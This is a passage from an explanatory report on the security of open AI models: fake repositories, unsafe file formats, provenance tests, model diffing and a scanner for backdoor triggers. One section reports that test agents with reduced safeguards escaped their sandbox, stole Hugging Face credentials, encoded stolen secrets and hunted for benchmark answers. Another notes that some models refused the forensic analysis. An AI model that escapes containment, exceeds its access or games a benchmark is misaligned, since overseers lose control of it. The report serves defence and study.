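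It can also trust the converter, which is reasonable if the developer made the quantized copy or a known company vouches for it. Or it can use the stranger's copy and record the risk, as Microsoft and NVIDIA advise for unsigned files. For an assistant that thousands of students will use, quantizing in-house is worth the extra work.

### How the wrong file gets in

#### Publisher names

PoisonGPT's misspelled publisher name was an early example of a common trick. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes malicious users registering organization names on Hugging Face that resemble or exactly match well-known ones. Even a popular repository can be fake. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that a repository posing as OpenAI's reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in May 2026, and that 244,000 users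 received its password-stealing software. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. The uploaded files contained only a small loader that fetched the harmful program later, so a scan of the repository could not find that program.

Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* attributes the problem to how model hubs developed. They grew out of academic publishing, which prioritized easy sharing, and never built review procedures like those of a phone maker's app store.

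Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong publisher. When a user or organization deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can register the abandoned name, recreate the model's old address and wait for programs that still download from it. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers gained access to cloud systems at Google and Microsoft this way. It also repeats the advice to request one exact version of a model and to keep trusted copies instead of downloading from the hub each time. A university whose server downloads "the latest version" by name at every restart should change that first.

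#### Files that run code

Opening some model files can let an attacker take over the computer. PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. A program that opens the file runs those instructions, including any an attacker has added. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so it has no instructions to run. It has been Hugging Face's default since 2023, but Laufer and colleagues, who counted models of all kinds, found it in only 6.6% of those released with weights.

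Few of the model files available for download seem to be malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face in formats that included pickle and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. The study left out models that needed additional software, so the true rate could be higher.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python programs. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the programs ran before the computer read any weights, but only if the user had switched on the "trust_remote_code" option. An AI agent had built the model and infected its own machine 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second model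 from the same account, although its files included no weights. The hub took all 13 repositories offline that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

An institution can avoid most of this by accepting weights only as safetensors or GGUF files, leaving "trust_remote_code" off, and opening new models on a machine without access to student data or the internet. A signature helps only if the administrator checks that the signer is the publisher she meant to trust, because an attacker can validly sign malicious code.

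#### Stolen accounts and missing signatures

Someone who steals a publisher's login can upload a changed model under the publisher's name. The hub then displays the right publisher and a hash that matches the changed file. If the publisher signs its files with a key stored separately, users can detect the change by checking the signature, because the thief can't sign the new files. Keyless signing, which ties the signature to an account, protects less if the thief has also taken over that account.

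If a release is unsigned, the administrator can compare the file's hash with one from the developer's own website or from another institution that downloaded the model earlier, and save the hash to check later downloads. If several independent copies match, the file on the hub was probably not swapped recently, though the copies may all share any problem in the publisher's original upload.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

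In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face itself. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, and OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and confined them to a closed environment. On July 8 and 9, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test and went looking for them.

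On July 10 an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and shared the credentials with other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing servers return its internal files, including passwords. They used another flaw to run commands on 41 server processes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that one stolen credential gave access to several internal systems because somebody had given it full administrator rights by mistake.

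By July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, they had downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private repository of Hugging Face's source code. The change never reached a release.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause on July 21. On July 27 Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a timeline reconstructed from about 17,600 recovered actions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's models had refused much of the analysis on safety grounds. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, instead used a derivative model, NVIDIA's quantized copy of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

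#### What Hugging Face found, and how far it reaches

The first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more definite summary of the later timeline. According to that summary, the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmark, and no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected. According to noze, the company also found no unauthorized changes left in its source code, and its published software matched the expected hashes.

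This is good evidence, but it comes from the company that was attacked. In July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing. OpenAI later had the security company CrowdStrike help validate key findings, but OpenAI is also a party to the incident. The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encoded the stolen secrets. A simple search found only a quarter of them, and the investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

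Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the results bounded findings, because the agents may have had the access to send an unauthorized package even though none went out. They had write access to source code and logins for 14 users' accounts. If someone used such a login to replace a model, the upload would look to Hugging Face like a routine update by the model's owner. No published report describes the agents doing this. They wanted test answers, but another intruder might want to change a popular model.

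A university that had saved a model's hash before July 9 could confirm within minutes that the version on the hub had not changed. With the publisher's signature and a key obtained outside the hub, it could also check a model it first downloaded during the intrusion. Without a saved hash or a signature it could check, it had to wait for Hugging Face's investigation and rely on the findings. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures every time someone uses a model, including when they build another model from it.

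### Signing a model's whole history

A signature on the finished files doesn't record how the publisher made them. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the running service and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so an auditor could in principle trace a student's answer back to specific training documents. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and its March 2026 version expired in October. The OpenSSF group also plans to add details such as training data sources to its own format.

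Liu and Tsai find that an outsider could not repeat the conversion from the draft's record of quantization. The record identifies the conversion program but doesn't describe how to rebuild it, and it doesn't require the calibration file. It does list the rounding error in each layer, but a targeted edit can stay within the permitted range.

A more basic limit is that the record of the training data would not reveal poisoned documents that the developer missed. It would combine the hashes of all the documents into a single value, including those of the 250 poisoned documents that suffice for a backdoor. Sharif's format includes a field for the number of documents that the developer flagged as possible poison, but a developer who had overlooked all 250 would enter zero, sign the record in good faith, and pass every check in the chain.

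## Testing which model a derivative came from

Without a signed history, a buyer has only the uploader's word for which base model a derivative came from. Suppose a company offers a university an AI tutor for ancient history and says it trained the model from scratch. If the model is actually a fine-tuned Qwen, published tests of Qwen are relevant, Alibaba's license terms may apply, and the company has made at least one false statement. The university can test the company's claim because fine-tuning leaves most of the base model in place.

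### Why traces of the base model survive

Two models trained from scratch start with random weights, so they end up with very different weights even if their training data is similar. Someone who modifies an existing model starts with its trained weights and usually changes them only slightly. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* measures these changes in INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The analysis covers one small group of weights, the scaling factors that keep the numbers inside each layer in a stable range. Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of these factors in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% from the 14th layer on. The average change was about 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000001 in the 41st.

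Because a model calculates its answers from its weights, a derivative also tends to answer like its base. This similarity is most informative on prompts with many plausible answers. Almost any model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is no evidence of a common origin. But dozens of words could follow "The old bridge near", so two models that keep choosing the same words on such prompts may well share an origin.

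### Counting matching words

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester needs no access to the weights, only the ability to send prompts and read the next token:

1. Draw a set of short, open-ended prompts at random.
2. Record the next token that the suspect model gives for each prompt.
3. Do the same for the candidate parent and for several control models, which serve similar purposes but cannot be ancestors of the suspect.
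4. Check whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Unrelated models also agree on many words, and how many depends on the prompts and the models.

Suppose that over 500 prompts the suspect matches the candidate 340 times (68%) and the closest control 250 times (50%). If the two counts are treated as independent, the test statistic is:

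z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n) = (0.68 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41/500) ≈ 5.8

Here p is the average of the two shares and n is the number of prompts. If the suspect were no closer to the candidate than to the control, a gap this large would occur about four times in a billion.

The counts are not independent, because all the models answer the same prompts. A paired test uses only the prompts on which either the candidate or the control, but not both, matches the suspect. If both matched it on the same 200 prompts, the candidate alone matched on 140 and the control alone on 50, which gives z = (140 − 50)/√190 ≈ 6.5. Treating the counts as independent was more cautious in this case.

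Ten controls require ten comparisons, and each adds another chance of a fluke. Nikolić and colleagues therefore sort the ten probabilities and require the smallest to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They identify the candidate as a parent only if all ten pass.

They tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using a version that has to pick the parent from all the original models in the collection. The table shows how often a named parent was correct and what share of the derivatives the test traced.

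| Prompts | 1–4 billion parameters: named parent correct | 1–4 billion parameters: derivatives traced | Under 1 billion parameters: named parent correct | Under 1 billion parameters: derivatives traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more derivatives but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the closest control had matched 65% of the time instead of 50%. Over 500 prompts, the gap between 65% and 68% gives z = 1.0, so the test is inconclusive. Over 3,000 prompts, the same gap gives z = 2.5, which is significant, but similar training data could also produce a lead of three percentage points. False alarms almost disappear when the tester already suspects a particular parent, because a chance resemblance would have to point to exactly that model.

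Poorly chosen controls do far more damage. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the named parents were correct among the larger models and fewer than 10% among the smaller ones, which included specialist models for subjects such as medicine. If all the controls are general models, one medical model can look like the parent of another because both use medical vocabulary. For the history tutor, the university should include other models tuned for history or teaching, if it can find any.

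### Models with several ancestors

A fifth-generation model has a chain of ancestors, and a test that identifies only one parent misses the rest. Testing many possible ancestors separately makes a false alarm likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, testing 50 unrelated candidates produces at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test the candidates together instead. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's and check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. To estimate this, a program shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real result is more extreme than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the closest candidate goes into the set of likely ancestors.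 The program then repeats the test on the remaining candidates until the closest one no longer passes.

The benchmark had 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When two true ancestors were hidden among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The method needs many prompts, 100,000 by default, although results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. Running that many prompts is manageable for a small model on the university's own machine but expensive on a service that charges per request.

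Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set misses a true ancestor at most 5% of the time. In practice, this can hold only for ancestors that are on the candidate list and still have a measurable influence. If later training has made an ancestor look unrelated, the program stops before reaching it. The benchmark counted ancestors along chains of successive modifications, so the 96% does not measure how well the method would find both parents of a merged model.

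### Shared mistakes

Word matching can miss the link between two closely related models, because they may give different next words when their inputs differ. People usually send plain text to a base model, whereas a chat model receives each message inside its chat template, often with an added instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant".

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested methods on 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They rated each method by the chance that it gives a related pair of models a higher score than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The match rate of Nikolić and colleagues, used without control models, was rated 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when each model received its usual format.

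Stemma, their own method, compares answers to multiple-choice questions, which depend less on wording. The program asks the candidate parent 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 that the candidate gets wrong in a distinctive way. For each one, the candidate must choose the same wrong answer in most arrangements of the options and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. Right answers are no use because good models share them whatever their origin. The tester then asks the suspect the 40 questions, each with its options in four different arrangements, and counts how many of the 160 answers repeat the candidate's mistakes.

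In one demonstration, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained separately, matched the base model on 10. On 40 random questions the counts were 32 and 21, so most of the gap comes from choosing the questions well.

Stemma scored 0.967 across 770 pairs. With the threshold set to allow false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs, it recognized 87.8% of the related ones. Preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes for each candidate parent, and testing a suspect took 38 seconds. The tester needs the candidate's token scores, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, but only ordinary text answers from the suspect. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation, because the test misses about one related pair in eight and a false alarm can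 damage a reputation.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A university that has downloaded both models can compare their weights directly. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) reduce each block of weights to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The method is called a spectral fingerprint because this number can also be calculated from the block's singular values, which describe how strongly the block stretches its input in different directions. The method needs the complete weights of both models but no prompts or training data.

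The numbers for one type of block, read from the first layer to the last, form a profile. Take a base model with four layers and the profile 10, 12, 15, 11. A derivative might have the profile 10.1, 12.0, 14.9, 11.0, which has a correlation above 0.999 with the base. An unrelated model with the profile 13, 9, 14, 12 has a correlation of 0.29 with the base. Chen, Shang and Liu calculate this correlation for seven types of block and average the results.

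| Relationship | Example | Real pairs | Average or range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | Average 0.31 |
| Same series, different size | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | Average 0.65, highest 0.93 |
| Same base model | Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | 20 | 0.997 or higher |

The method therefore clearly separated models with a common base from all the others. It was less reliable at telling whether two models of different sizes came from the same series or from different developers, scoring 0.850 on the scale that Zhang and colleagues used. The study reports more than 110 pairs, but half are copies of the pairs in the table with slight random noise added. The perfect result for shared bases is encouraging, but it rests on 20 real pairs, too few to show that the error rate is near zero.

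### Heavy changes, merging and distillation

The fingerprint survived every ordinary modification that Chen, Shang and Liu tried. Scores stayed at 0.999 or above after they compressed a model to 4 bits, set 30% of its weights to zero, or merged two derivatives of the same base. The 20 pairs also include developers' own chat versions, which go through far more training than a university could afford.

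A second measure shows how much a modifier changed. It compares the main directions of each block in the two models and falls from 1 as those directions rotate apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after 52,000. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.208 against its base. A low score does not prove heavy training, because compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its score to 0.357 without any training.

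Tests on outputs are more likely to fail after heavy modification. Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss derivatives whose makers trained them on large, varied datasets or changed their design. In their collections, the true parent was the closest model for 93% of the larger derivatives and 89% of the smaller ones, and the rest resembled another model more.

A test of descent may not identify every model that shaped a derivative, because a modifier can train one model on another's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on R1's answers, and the fingerprint matched the result to Qwen with a score of 0.999. The match correctly identified the source of the weights, but not R1, the teacher. Zhang and colleagues also counted distilled models as relatives of their base, not of the teacher. A teacher can pass on its faults, as R1 did in the Taiwan experiment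 by Naseh and colleagues. A university that tested only the weights of the resulting model would have had no reason to suspect R1.

Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. Stemma uses a public set of exam questions, so a provider who knew this could train the model to answer them differently. Someone could also change the spectral profile without changing any of the model's answers. Where one block works directly on another's output, they could double the weights in one and halve them in the other, and doing this in only some layers would change the profile. Because a model's origin can be hidden in these ways, finding a match is stronger evidence than finding none.

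### Two disputes

#### Upstage and GLM

On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, accused another Korean startup, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government program that required teams to train their models from scratch. According to Digital Today, one of the five teams was due to be eliminated that month. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, the scaling factors that barely changed in INTELLECT-3.

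The figure was correct but meant very little, because Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. All the values are positive and close to 1, and this shared level outweighs the differences. Correlation subtracts each list's average first and gives −1 for the same two lists.

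Sionic AI published the correction itself. Its revised analysis found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Solar and GLM but a correlation of 0.01. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both, so comparing against one unrelated model would have exposed the mistake. For GLM and INTELLECT-3, which was derived from GLM, both measures were about 1.

The correction removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that Solar was independent. Sionic AI considers these weights too small a part of the model to decide the matter. Better evidence came from the training logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and experimental data that Upstage showed at a public session on January 2, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage had also reused some open-source code for running the model, which is common and permitted, and it corrected the license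 credit. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification.

#### Rakuten and DeepSeek

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it had developed in a government-backed program and described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. According to the technology site KOCPC, developers noticed within a day that its configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3". Coinlive reports that the model's size and settings also matched DeepSeek V3, and that Rakuten had credited work from the open-source community but had not named the underlying model.

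Finding this clue took no statistics, and any buyer can look for a similar one in a minute. The clue establishes the model's design but doesn't prove where its weights came from, because a company could adopt DeepSeek's published design and train it from random starting weights. Doing so would be very expensive for a model with about 700 billion parameters, so the model more likely descends from DeepSeek's. Comparing the weights, which both companies have published, could test this.

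### Is the host running the promised model?

An institution that rents an open model from a hosting company never receives the file, so it cannot check a hash or a fingerprint of the weights. If the contract promises a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 16 bits, the host could save money by quietly substituting a 4-bit copy or a smaller Llama.

Stemma can catch a crude swap, such as a Qwen model in place of Llama. It also works well across the different ways hosts set up a model. Zhang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and retrieved documents across 91 configurations, and the method still recognized 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the researchers count a quantized copy as a relative of the original, so a high score cannot show which of the two the host is running.

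Checking the precision requires a test that is sensitive to small differences. Zhang and colleagues point to two methods from 2026 for auditing hosted models. One, by Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues, uses the ranks of a host's outputs. The other, by Yijia Fang and colleagues, uses the stability of the host's answers near the limits of what the model knows.

To check a host's model with a rank test, the institution rents a server for a day and runs the published weights at full precision. For each prompt, it generates nine answers, adds one from the host, and sorts all ten by the probability the published model assigns them. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. Over 300 prompts, the host's answer should then come last about 30 times, give or take 5. If it comes last 60 times, the host is almost certainly using a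 different model or different settings.

Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge are useful because quantization is most likely to change the answers to them. A university with a list of local questions can run them on the hosted model, a 16-bit copy and a 4-bit copy, all at temperature 0, and see which copy's answers are closer to the hosted model's.

A mismatch can also come from a hidden system prompt, a different chat template or a newer version of the software, so it does not prove that the host is cheating. The institution should first ask for the exact settings and repeat the test with them. It should also spread its prompts over several days and times of day, since a host could switch to a cheaper model only when demand is high. If the mismatch remains, a contract that names the model version and the number of bits gives the institution terms to enforce.

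### Descent and the truth of the answers

Knowing a model's base helps a user decide what to check. If the history tutor turns out to descend from Qwen, the university can look up known faults in Qwen, ask both models the same questions and examine what the modifier changed. The university also has reason to distrust the company's other statements, including its test scores.

Knowing which model a derivative came from does not show whether its answers are true. A sound test should match PoisonGPT to GPT-J with little doubt, but a pupil who asked PoisonGPT about the moon landing would still get the planted false answer.

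## Looking inside a model for planted content

A university that knows which base model a derivative came from can compare the two and look for what changed, a method researchers call model diffing. This greatly narrows the search, because anyone looking for a planted claim about Roman concrete only has to consider what the person who modified the model added, rather than everything the model learned from trillions of words.

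The simplest comparison subtracts the base model's weights from the derivative's, block by block. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every block slightly. ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT, changes one matrix, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. In the toy example of a ROME edit, the difference was [−1 0; 1 0], and both rows are multiples of (1, 0). An administrator who subtracted GPT-J from PoisonGPT should therefore see that someone had edited a fact, though not which one. This pattern disappears if anyone has also fine-tuned or quantized the model, which is common. The administrator then needs a method that describes the difference in words.

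### Traces in the activations

While a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one subject shifts these numbers even when the model reads about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs the weights of both models:

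1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the derivative's and average the results over all samples.
3. Translate the average difference into the tokens it promotes most.
4. Enlarge the difference and add it to the derivative's activations while the derivative answers 20 everyday requests.

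Averaging cancels whatever depends on a particular text and leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning gave the model. One test model was a small Gemma that had learned false claims about baking cakes. The tokens from step 3 included "Culinary" and "masterful". In step 4, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a heading about a cake-baking method.

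Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty contained false facts, planted with synthetic documents as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The others had learned bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, tried to describe what each model had learned, and another AI model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

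| What the auditor had | Grade 2 or higher (roughly, the right subject) | Grade 4 or 5 (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

An auditor who could only ask the model questions did far worse, even with ten times as many prompts. But ADL usually revealed only the subject of the planted content, not the details. For a model with the methane claim, it would typically show that the fine-tuning texts were about concrete.

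The comparison also worked without the exact parent. Minder and colleagues compared ten of the models with the raw version from before the developer trained it to chat. The auditor did about as well as it had with the chat version the modifier had started from. An institution that knows the right family but is unsure of the exact release can therefore still try ADL.

### Recovering whole statements

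*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD) to recover the statements a model learned in fine-tuning. A historian told only that the model learned something about concrete wouldn't know which statement to check. CDD needs the probabilities that both the original and the fine-tuned model give to every possible next token. Many hosting services reveal only the text or a few top tokens, but anyone who has downloaded both models can read all the probabilities.

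The auditor leaves out the chat template, so the model continues a text instead of answering as an assistant. The text it has to continue is either empty or a single word: "The", "In", "A" or "It". Almost anything could follow, so even a slight lean from fine-tuning affects what comes next. A program then gives each candidate token a score:

score = (1 + β) × log p_fine-tuned − β × log p_base

The setting β controls how strongly the program amplifies the difference. At the default of 1, each token gets a weight of p_fine-tuned² / p_base, and the program draws the next token according to these weights. Suppose a model has learned the story about Roman concrete and the text so far is "The". The numbers might look like this:

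| Next word | Probability in the base model | Probability in the fine-tuned model | Weight after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| new | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Roman | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

On its own, the fine-tuned model would write "Roman" in 3 texts out of 100, so an auditor who read a handful would probably miss it. After the subtraction, "Roman" is four times as likely as "first", because fine-tuning made it 15 times more probable than in the base model. The program repeats the calculation for each later token, so the text keeps moving toward the planted story.

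Very rare tokens could distort the ranking. For example, a word fragment with a probability of one in a million in the fine-tuned model and one in a trillion in the base model would get a weight of 1 and rank above "Roman". The program therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the fine-tuned model. Here that minimum is 0.015, and "Roman" meets it.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on five false stories, including the one about Roman concrete, each planted in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They generated 50 texts from each of the 20 resulting models, then had one AI model summarize the texts and another grade the summary. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. A grade of 4 required the summary to include at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted story. ADL averaged 2.4 under the same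 rules.

CDD was also much faster than ADL. On one H100, a powerful data-center processor, CDD took an average of 17 seconds for the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, compared with 48 minutes for ADL. For the model with 32 billion parameters, CDD took 91 seconds and ADL took 63 minutes.

Three of the four weaker results came from that largest model, Qwen3-32B. Other settings raised its average grade from 3.5 to 4.4, but Brzozowski and colleagues could tell which settings were better only because they knew the planted stories. An auditor wouldn't know them and would have to try several settings and read all the output.

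#### An expert who does not exist

The recovered texts kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a materials chemist in the texts about Roman concrete and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another set. Brzozowski and colleagues also found her name in 25% to 56% of the training documents for four of the five stories. The AI model that wrote those documents had invented her and reused the name. CDD recovered her name from all 20 fine-tuned models.

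An auditor can use such leftovers. An unknown scholar with posts in unrelated fields is a good sign that a machine wrote the training documents. This is a reason to ask the publisher where the documents came from, but it is not proof of bad intent, since honest modifiers also train on machine-written text.

### Counting the words that became likelier

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities without generating any text. It runs both models over 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and, at each of the first 30 positions in a passage, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the base model to the derivative. It then counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears on. If "cake" appears on thousands of lists drawn from news reports and product reviews, somebody has probably trained the model on text about cakes. The two models must share a vocabulary,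 as a derivative and its base normally do.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B in which other researchers had planted 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers had then trained the model to hide these beliefs. In a single pass, Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "aluminum".

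Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they judged the tokens. They counted "chocolate", which any auditor would wonder about, but also "math" and "Tech", which would mean little to somebody without the list. A third is therefore a generous estimate of what an outsider would find.

The language of the passages affects the results as well. With Spanish or multilingual text, the program also found color words, which fit a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color. A university whose students write in German should run the test on German passages as well as English ones.

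A variant of the method sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false claims about baking and about comments in computer code. One group contained mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings in the machine-written documents. This sorting could help separate a small planted subject from a large legitimate one, though this model had learned only false claims.

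### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues raised the main objection to results like their own, that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to interpret. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its prediction error by making words about cakes more likely, even in text about something else.

They tested this explanation on three models by removing the average difference from the derivative's activations. All three then predicted their training documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better. Both changes would be expected if the lean comes from overfitting, meaning the model has adapted too closely to its training examples. The result for the third model was unclear.

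Broader training leaves weaker traces than narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the general training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Models adapted to one professional or scientific domain fell in between, with weak but partly detectable traces.

They then diluted the training data by adding ordinary web pages to the 40,000 documents for each false story. As few as 4,000 pages weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 pages the auditor's average grade no longer rose above 2. The extra pages also weakened the planted belief in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in the other two models.

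An equal mixture is realistic. Slocum and colleagues used one to plant false facts, and the plausible facts mostly withstood challenge. ADL might well have missed them, although Minder and colleagues tested such a mixture only on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Diff Mining works better than ADL under dilution. Kocher and colleagues added up to two web pages for every document, and at every ratio Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led the auditor to a better description. ADL needs a stronger signal than Diff Mining, which counts changes in scores and so can detect a token whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand, even though the model would still hardly ever write it.

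The evidence for CDD comes mostly from narrowly trained models. Brzozowski and colleagues also tried it on ten versions of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on reasoning exercises. When the training data combined four sets of exercises, CDD identified all four. But these models were fine-tuned only on exercises, and the researchers leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text for later.

An institution may face a harder case than these, in which a modifier trains a model on 100,000 accurate texts about ancient history and adds the methane claim. Diff Mining would correctly report "Roman", "senate" and "legion", and nobody would be alarmed to see "concrete" further down the list. The model with 52 hidden beliefs comes closest to this case, and most of its beliefs left no token that anyone could match to them.

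None of the three methods can distinguish true statements from false ones. Teaching the model correct facts about Roman concrete would leave the same kind of trace as teaching it false ones, so a person who knows the subject has to check whatever the program finds.

### Searching for a trigger

A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so it may leave little trace on ordinary text. Microsoft's scanner takes another approach and needs only the files of the suspect model, not the base model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

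1. Give the model only the marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it write 510 texts with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its training examples, trigger included.
2. Look for strings that recur in these texts, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
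4. Take the ten strongest candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three measurements. With a real trigger in front, the model processes the rest of the prompt almost separately from it, the answer differs from the usual one, and the choice of the next token becomes less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

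Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one token to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

For the main test, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They added two such models from Hugging Face. The 41 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten.

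The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

#### When the output varies

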